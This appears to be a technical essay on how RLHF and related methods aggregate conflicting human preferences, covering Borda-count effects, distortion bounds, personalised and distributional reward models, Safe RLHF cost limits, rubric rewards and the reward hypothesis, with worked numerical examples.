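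In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently beat both RLHF and Nash baselines, and it could improve answers from models it hadn't trained with. The Leader on its own did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower sees a first draft before it answers, so each answer takes two rounds of generation, and part of its advantage may come from the extra computation rather than the different game.

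## One utility function for many people

A pooled utility function can match every win rate exactly and still lead to a poor choice for the people who supplied the comparisons. This can happen with only two responses, without a preference cycle.

Suppose 60% of people value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.4, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.64 against 0.36. Let each person choose by the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, picking A with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(A)-u(B)))$. Here $\beta$ measures how consistent people are, and a larger value means fewer mistakes. The pooled win rate of A is then

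$$0.6\,\sigma(0.2\beta) + 0.4\,\sigma(-\beta).$$

This comes to about 44% with $\beta = 5$, so training favours B, and about 59% with $\beta = 20$, so training favours A. The switch happens at a $\beta$ of about 8.

More consistent annotators therefore make the result worse, because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. With $\beta = 5$, the minority already picks B more than 99% of the time, so greater consistency can hardly add to its influence. The majority prefers A only mildly, so its rate of picking A can still rise, from 73% to 98%. If nobody ever made a mistake, each comparison would count as one vote, however much the outcome mattered to the voter.

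The problem can't be detected from the fit, because with only one pair of responses a utility function can reproduce any win rate. For $\beta = 20$, it does so with a gap of 0.36 in A's favour. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win comparisons, would also choose A, since A wins more than half of them.

### Average win rate instead of average utility

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, provided every response can have its own score. A response's Borda count, a measure taken from voting theory, is the average probability that it wins against another response. The result holds for any "hidden context", their term for whatever influences a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions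 the annotator followed.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to one response's score can't reduce the loss further. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(U(y)-U(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a random response from the pool that supplies the comparisons. The left side is the Borda count of $y$. The right side rises with $U(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

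Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary noise but fails when one group has a strong interest in a particular response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Leaving it out hurts the few who need the grant far more than it helps the others, but Borda count still favors leaving it out because most users prefer that.

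Ignoring the intensity of preferences is sometimes reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous. When annotators make no errors, Borda count caps each person's influence by replacing their utility for a response with its percentile among their utilities for all responses.

The same cap favours compromises, and Halpern and colleagues report the long-standing complaint that Borda count favours bland options. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count. However, they win only 50.3%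 of comparisons with either alternative, so the policy would clearly favour them only if the KL penalty's weight $\lambda$ were around 0.01 or less.

Real reward models depart from the theorem because they compute all their scores from shared features. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that, as a result, a linear reward model can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which discards the size of the minority.

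### The ranking depends on the opponents

A response's average win rate, or Borda count, depends on which other responses it is compared with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size assign utilities of 6 and 3 to response 1, 1 and 9 to response 2, and 4 and 4 to response 3. Response 2 has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda count if response 3 makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison and the other two share the rest equally. If response 3 makes up 4%, response 1 has the highest Borda count, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the ranking.

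Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They inferred each group's utilities from its answers, then changed how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The result is only a rough guide to how often this happens in RLHF, because people were answering survey questions rather than judging chatbot responses, and the utilities depend on the model used to infer them from shares of answers.

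Language models add to the problem by writing many versions of the same answer. Each paraphrase adds another comparison with the same kind of answer, so responses that people tend to prefer to that kind move up the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, but someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

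Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to finish ahead of its closest rival can vote against that rival every time, even when they think the other option is worse. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging annotators so that honest reporting is their best strategy. The proof assumes a particular formula for what annotators want. Misreporting seems a smaller concern with paid contractors than with people who will use the resulting model.

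### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. In the opening example, choosing A gives a ratio of $0.64/0.36$, or about 1.8. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio that any population can produce. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same $\beta$, and that comparisons are unlimited. If a KL constraint limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, the best achievable policy must satisfy the same constraint.

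Their bounds use the quantity

$$c(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.1 for $\beta = 1$, 2.5 for $\beta = 5$ and 10 for $\beta = 20$.

| Method | Distortion without a KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, at most $c(\beta)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and has no limit for some ways of pairing responses |
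| Nash learning | $c(\beta)$ | $c(\beta)$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $c(\beta)$ | At least $c(\beta)$ |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

The quantity $c(\beta)$ measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. It is the curve's slope at zero, $L = 1/4$, divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap, $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Gölz and colleagues fit the curve between two straight lines. Averaging a straight line over people gives a formula that contains only average utilities, written $\bar U$ here:

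$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,\bar U(y) - \ell\,\bar U(y')\big).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when $y$ comes from the Nash policy and $y'$ from the best one. This means $L\,\bar U(\text{Nash})$ is at least $\ell\,\bar U(\text{best})$, so the best policy's average utility is at most $L/\ell = c(\beta)$ times the Nash policy's. The proof for RLHF must compare both the chosen response and the best one with an average opponent, so it uses the straight lines twice and gives $c(\beta)^2$.

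### The part no method can avoid

Suppose $\beta = 5$ and there are many possible responses, one of which is S. Twenty percent of people value S at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value S at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The average utility is 0.2 for S and 0.08 for every other response.

S wins $0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378$, or 50.1%, of its comparisons. With a slightly smaller minority, S would win exactly 50%, as every other response already does against the rest. If each person then supplies one anonymous comparison, the data look the same whichever response is S. Any algorithm can therefore find S only by luck, and it loses a factor of nearly 2.5 however much data it has.

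This loss comes from how developers collect the data. If each person compared several pairs, the same 20% would keep choosing S, and a method could detect that pattern, but RLHF and Nash learning don't. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies to both, because neither favours a response that loses to all the others.

### What the worst case leaves out

The exponential bound for RLHF comes from a very unusual dataset. For example, let $\beta = 10$, and suppose nearly everyone values response $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while one person in 5,000 values $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. The average utility is about 0.1 for $a$ and 0.0002 for $b$. Both almost always lose to $c$, but because of its rare supporters, $b$ wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time, against 0.022% for $a$). If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the reward model scores $b$ above $a$. Now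 suppose the reference model almost never writes $c$, and the KL constraint keeps the policy from writing it more often. The policy then produces $b$ instead of $a$, and achieves about a five-hundredth of the average utility it could have had.

For this to happen, $a$ and $b$ must each make up less than about one in 21,000 of the sampled responses, even though the reference model almost always writes one of the two. In practice, the responses annotators compare usually come from the model in training or a closely related one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. Their only lower bound for that case is the one that grows in proportion to $\beta$.

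The bounds also don't show which method does better on an ordinary population. In the opening example with $\beta = 20$, RLHF and Nash learning both choose A and lose the same amount, despite Nash learning's better guarantee. The ratio also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of where to set zero utility. Adding 1 to every utility in that example doesn't change any comparison, but it lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.2.

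*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the population's average, not subgroups. It examines whether a method could achieve the same guarantee for several possibly overlapping groups at once, when the developer names the groups in advance. The obvious approach is to treat every combination of memberships as a separate group. With ten overlapping groups, that means up to 1,024 learning problems, each with a small share of the data.

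### What an even split can mean

In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples), and 48% favoured equal treatment across race and religion. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures because the near-tie conceals clear differences between groups. The privileges had the support of 73% of Malay respondents, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Anonymous comparisons would show the near-tie but not these differences.

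Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a pooled win rate can't distinguish stable disagreement from noise or from people who had no preference and had to pick something. Three populations can all produce a win rate of 50%:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Chooses "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
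| Two equal camps with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer should average out noise, may need personalised models for firm camps, and should ask a better question when people have no preference. Asking the same person twice identifies the camps, and letting people abstain identifies the missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the first two columns is exactly half the variance of people's stable leanings, measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

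The method treats repeated answers as independent, apart from the person's stable leaning. Someone who remembers their first answer may simply repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a stable leaning. The method also analyses each pair of responses separately. For pairs like those in the simulations, its guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated judgements per pair, although in the simulations it reliably identified the three populations with no more than 64. The tests used only synthetic data.

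Chua and colleagues asked twenty Malaysian participants to rate chatbot responses to 107 prompts on locally contentious subjects, and allowed them to accept more than one response per prompt. Each prompt had three responses and three raters. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the raters. They conclude that picking a single winner discards responses with majority support.

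The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each rating were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported responses, which nearly matches the study's result. The written justifications are better evidence, since some refer to local or historical context. For instance, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, depending on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or the larger country. The study also didn't train a reward model. A reward model that gave two widely accepted responses nearly equal scores would preserve much of the information lost by picking a single winner.

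### More information from each annotator

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to rank responses by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for annotators who make no errors, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous link function. Small additions to the data can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of types if utilities have a suitable structure, such as a weighted sum of known features.

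Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by the same person to estimate how much people's utility gaps vary. They then correct the DPO formula with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,v,$$

where $m$ is the average gap, $v$ is its variance across people, and $\sigma''$ is the curvature of the logistic function. For the opening example with $\beta = 1$, the plain formula $\sigma(m)$ predicts a win rate of 43.0% for A, the corrected one predicts 43.6%, and the true rate is 43.7%. With $\beta = 5$, the predictions are 20% and 61%, and the true rate is 44%. The correction works for mild disagreement and overshoots when people differ strongly, which is when a developer most needs it.

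If someone from every group judges every pair, the average utility gap between options A and B can be calculated exactly from the unanimous verdicts alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that all of them pick A, divided by the probability that all of them pick B, is $e$ raised to the sum of their utility gaps. Shirali and colleagues tested this method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups who wanted long, short or medium-length conversations. The reward model's ranking matched the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For DPO, the figures were 71.7% with the method and 67.4% without it.

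The drawback is that the method discards every split verdict. In the opening example, a panel of three majority members and two minority members would be unanimous about 2% of the time with $\beta = 5$, and about six times in a million with $\beta = 20$. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, no loss that trains the policy directly can use the split verdicts and still guarantee finding the best policy.

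People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so decision times may be a less expensive source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and decision times together can identify the average preference, even when annotators are anonymous. The proof assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before deciding. Otherwise, a slow answer could come from a cautious annotator with a strong preference.

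### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could also maximise the utility of the worst-off group instead of the average utility, as Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. In the opening example, this method would give A and B half the time each, so both groups would get an average utility of 0.5. The minority would do much better than with A, but the population average would be 0.5 instead of the 0.64 that B would give.

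Shirali and colleagues object that we can't learn from comparisons which group is worst off. Adding 0.5 to both of the majority's utilities changes none of its choices, but the max-min policy would then give B 92% of the time. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities avoid this problem. A developer can still set a zero point, for example by giving each group's least favourite response a utility of 0, but that would be a defensible judgement about fairness rather than something learned from the data.

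Averaging utilities also requires a judgement, because it assumes that everyone's utilities share a common scale. Groups that answer less consistently get smaller fitted gaps between options. If the minority in the example were a quarter as consistent as the majority, its fitted gap would shrink to a quarter of its size, and the average of the fitted utilities would favour A. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

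### A range of utilities for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right).$$

The range represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink with more data, unlike the uncertainty that ensembles of reward models try to measure.

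They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The hidden context here is the instruction the annotators followed rather than who they were. When they mixed the two kinds of comparison, the responses themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in utility, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. This drop made the conflict detectable without any labels for it.

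They then scored each response cautiously, using the bottom 1% of its predicted range. This matters for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, because such answers can look helpful to one set of annotators and harmful to the other. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score on 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. With cautious scoring, the best version did so on 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. Without cautious scoring, the same version did so on 32.1%, so the improvement came from the caution.

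The ranges don't recover average utility. In the formula above, $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time only if its mean utility is higher, so a pooled win rate of 59% for A would still put A's mean above B's. The method also treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. If annotators made no errors, 60% of them would prefer A in the opening example, but independent draws from the true ranges would put A ahead only 36% of the time. The ranges are therefore more useful for finding contested responses than for deciding what to do about them.

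### A utility function for each person

If the system knows who is asking, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority. Average utility in the opening example then rises to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.76$, higher than any single policy can reach.

Nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so Park and colleagues have everyone share most of one. A common network turns each response into a short list of features, and each person $i$ has their own weights $\theta_i$ on them:

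$$U_i(x,y) = \langle \psi(x,y),\, \theta_i \rangle.$$

Everyone's comparisons help train $\psi$, so each person's own comparisons only have to determine a few weights. When someone has made too few comparisons even for that, Park and colleagues sort people into clusters and fit one utility function to each cluster. Larger clusters give more data per function but ignore more of the differences between their members. Park and colleagues' guarantees assume that everyone's utility depends on the same features, and that people's weights vary enough to reveal all of those features.

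Personalised utilities also help a developer who needs a single policy. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging them, using the average to relabel the comparisons, and training on the new labels as usual. Unlike the method based on unanimous verdicts, this method can learn from comparisons on which people disagree. It still requires everyone's utilities to be on a common scale.

These methods all require data on which comparisons came from the same person, and some datasets don't include it. According to *MixDPO* (2026), HH-RLHF came from about 115 annotators, but the released data doesn't identify who made each comparison. PRISM, by contrast, has more than 1,500 annotators and records their demographics and values.

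Even with good data, a developer may not want a different answer for every user. Shirali and colleagues argue that a shared notion of truth or safety sometimes matters more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

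## Several criteria, hard limits and variety in one number

Even for one perfectly consistent person, a utility function has to put everything they care about on a single scale. Suppose a response's utility is its helpfulness minus $\nu$ times its harm. Whatever $\nu$ is, a large enough gain in helpfulness makes up for any given harm.

A developer may instead want a limit on harmful responses that no gain in helpfulness can outweigh. A penalty larger than the whole helpfulness range does not guarantee this, because training maximizes average reward. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and each harmful response incurs a penalty of 11. A policy that gives a harmful response once in a thousand times loses only 0.011 on average, and a gain of 0.02 in average helpfulness outweighs that.

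### A separate model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate. Their annotators mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete answer might rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

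The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness comparisons and the safe and unsafe labels train a cost model $C$. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone can't determine. The loss treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has cost 0 and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. A positive cost therefore means "harmful" on every prompt.

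Dai and colleagues first state the goal as maximising helpfulness while every response has a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where the developer chooses $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. The program trains the policy on $R - \nu C$ and keeps adjusting $\nu$, raising it when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is safely below.

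After three rounds of this training, human annotators judged 2.5% of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.1%. The model's Elo ratings, which summarise pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one criterion at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a little surprising, because with a KL penalty and a policy that can represent any distribution, some fixed $\nu$ should lead to the same policy as the limit. The adjustable weight probably did better because it can find that value, which seven widely spaced values could easily miss,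 and because it changes during training.

A limit on the average is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, and the average cost may not exceed 0:

| Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 3 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the harmful answer breaks the limit. But a policy that gives the harmful answer half the time and refuses the other half has an average cost of 0, which meets the limit because the very safe refusals offset the harmful answers. Its average helpfulness is 1.5, so it beats always giving the cautious answer.

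Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. Any such guarantee depends on the cost model's accuracy, and Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two.

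*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues for applying limits to individual actions. The system first discards any action that violates a constraint, such as one on privacy, deception or severe safety risks, and then picks the most helpful action left. If none are left, or it is unclear whether a constraint applies, not answering may be the right choice. *SPA* (2025) goes further and ranks harmlessness strictly ahead of helpfulness, although its training method only approximates this order. If the order were followed exactly, helpfulness would almost never matter, because two responses rarely have the same harmlessness score. A threshold avoids this problem because all responses that pass it count as equally safe.

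### Rubrics bring back the weighted sum

Developers now often divide quality into many more than two criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response satisfies. Alternatively, the model uses the whole list to assign one overall score.

With a weighted sum, several minor strengths can outweigh a serious error. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose and 1 point each for six other qualities. An answer that gets the dose wrong and everything else right scores 6 out of 11, while one that gets only the dose right scores 5.

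*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies trained on weighted sums scored higher but gave worse answers. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the loss. Grouping them so that a response had to satisfy a whole group to get credit recovered a third, and having the judge score the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%. Most of the loss remained in both cases, so the weighted sum may not be the only cause.

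A criterion's actual influence may also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good from bad responses by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. If satisfying one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and satisfying another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much even though the weights are equal. Rounding each score to yes or no removes this imbalance but creates many ties.

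Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a method from exam scoring. They treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality and give more weight to the criteria that reveal more about it. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average criterion score was 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, so it doesn't suit criteria that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

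GRPO creates a further problem when it adds the criteria together before comparing responses within a group. Suppose four responses satisfy two equally weighted criteria as follows:

| | First criterion | Second criterion | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
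| Response 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO uses the sum, so it treats the first three responses identically. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding the scores before scaling them discards all information about which scores produced a total. *GDPO* (2026) instead scales each criterion separately within the group, then adds the results and rescales them over the batch. It reports more stable and accurate training than with GRPO.

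Scaling the criteria separately still produces one number per response, and it introduces its own trade-off between the criteria. Response 3 gets the largest advantage because it satisfies the rarer criterion. That may help the policy learn a difficult skill, but the rarer criterion isn't necessarily more valuable.

### When can one reward express a goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a preference relation between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the goal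 if and only if five conditions hold.

The first four are the conditions for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns time and requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

Language easily breaks the fifth condition. Putting "It is false that" in front of two sentences can reverse which one is better, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference. The fifth condition is necessary only if the reward can't depend on earlier steps, though. If only the first four hold, the reward for a step can be the change it makes to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward. This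 isn't a problem for a language model, because the state already contains the full text.

A limit on average cost violates two of the first four conditions, even with the full text. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small decision problem, and the three responses above show it too. Always giving the cautious answer is better than always giving the harmful one, because the harmful policy exceeds the limit. If we mix each policy half and half with refusals, both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with harmful answers is now better because it is more helpful (1.5 against 0.5). Independence rules out this reversal.

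A hard limit also violates continuity. The cautious answer is better than the refusal, which is better than the harmful answer, so continuity requires some mixture of the cautious and harmful answers to be exactly as good as refusing. No such mixture exists, because any share of harmful answers breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than refusing, and without harmful answers only the cautious answer is left, which is better than refusing.

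This is consistent with the earlier point that a fixed $\nu$ can reproduce the limited policy, because the right $\nu$ depends on the prompts and the available responses. A developer who changes either may need a new value, whereas a utility function has to work for all prompts and responses.

### Incomparable responses and forced choices

Completeness rules out incomparable pairs, of which Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

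A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose a grieving user asks for advice, and an annotator has no preference between a frank reply and a consoling one. If she is indifferent, fixing a clumsy phrase in the frank reply will make her prefer it, but if she can't compare the replies, she will still have no preference.

Suppose the form requires her to choose anyway. She picks at random when comparing the consoling reply with either version of the frank one, but prefers the improved frank reply to the clumsy one 90% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the improved frank reply first, the consoling one second and the clumsy one last. It predicts that she would prefer the improved frank reply to the consoling one 64% of the time, although she has no view on that pair.

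A model has to write something, so every policy makes trade-offs between criteria. Keeping the criteria separate does not avoid that judgement, since Dai and colleagues still have to choose a limit. But making trade-offs is not enough to give a policy a utility function, which requires the same rates of exchange in every decision. A policy with a limit on average cost always reaches a decision without meeting that requirement.

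An annotator who is forced to choose between two replies may not prefer either. If a developer knew that the replies were incomparable rather than equally good, the model could offer both or ask the user which kind of help they want. Equal scores don't distinguish these two cases.

### Goals that no reward can capture

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) look for goals that violate the reward hypothesis when rewards depend only on the current state and action. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions is acceptable. No reward of this kind makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. When the researchers drew goals at random for small environments, some were impossible to express with such rewards in nearly every setting they tried.

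Suppose, for example, that a response contains two words that can each be spelled the British or American way, and either is fine as long as both match. If the reward for each word ignores the other word, the two consistent versions have the same combined reward as the two mixed versions. So if both consistent versions get the highest reward, both mixed versions must get it too.

This counterexample no longer holds when the state contains the full text, because the score can then depend on both words at once. A complete record isn't always necessary. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reward machines, which keep a limited memory of earlier events, can express a similar goal.

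The same problem arises across conversations. A company might not mind which of two names a model uses for a product, as long as it always uses the same one. The text of one conversation doesn't show which name the model uses in the others, so a score for each response can't reward consistency between them unless the developer first picks a name.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples still applies, in a different form, when the state is the full text. In it, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can make one better than the other. Many such states exist, since a policy may specify behaviour after a sentence it would never write. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a difference in goals, because both policies produce the same outcomes. But a developer may still care what the model would do if someone else put that sentence in its context.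 The developer can address this by including such text in the training prompts, which makes the state reachable.

### Why the best policy repeats itself

Variety is also a property of several responses together. Someone who asks for a story idea on ten occasions may want ten different ideas, even if one idea is slightly better than the rest. The utility function scores each response separately, so it can't reward variety across the ten responses, though it can reward variety within a single response that lists ten ideas.

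Maximising the average score works against variety. Expected utility, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,U(x,y)$, is linear in the policy's probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one always raises it. If A scores even slightly higher than B, the best policy never gives B. Maximising expected utility therefore never requires a mix of responses, whereas the equilibrium of a preference game may require one when preferences are cyclic.

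The KL penalty changes this. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, so that the utility gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The optimal policy gives A this often:

| Reference model gives A | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 14% | 87% | 100% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 99.8% | 100% |

Besides the effect of $\lambda$ described earlier, an uneven reference model distorts the annotators' preference even at $\lambda = 1$.

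Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on this distortion in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme case, in which the trained model practically ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse." When they sampled pairs of responses from two small reference models, the probability these models gave one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

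Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is larger for less likely responses. The policy then maximises average utility plus entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{U(x,y)}$, which reproduces the 60–40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities. They prove that no other bonus based only on a response's own probability does this, apart from changes that don't affect the optimum. The method is equivalent to using a KL penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and a reference model that assigns every possible text the same probability.

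The method failed in its pure form because most possible texts are gibberish. With the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, perplexity (lower for more predictable text) rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold and kept the KL penalty elsewhere. In theory the threshold applies to whole responses, but the values they used, between 0.1 and 0.5, make sense only for individual tokens, because almost no complete response is that likely.

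The modified method brought the policy's preferences closer to the reward model's. The average divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But the Llama responses became more than twice as long, and their diversity, which Xiao and colleagues measure by entropy, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Comparing the probabilities of two exact texts is also a flawed way to measure a model's preferences. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the lopsided probabilities may come from differences in length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. A long answer recommending tea may be far less likely than a short one recommending coffee, even if the model recommends each drink half the time across all wordings. Matching preferences between exact texts can also create a bias. If there are 100 good ways to recommend coffee and 10 to recommend tea, and all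 of them score the same, the ideal policy under this method recommends coffee 91% of the time.

Matching the annotators by giving B 40% of the time may be fair if they disagree about taste. But if A is correct and they miss this 40% of the time, matching reproduces their mistakes. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for questions without a single correct answer.

### Did annotators judge the outcome or the decision?

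A score can also mislead if annotators judged something other than what the training algorithm assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that people judge how good the decisions were, measured by regret. It compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with one of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car hasn't hit anything yet, so its clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

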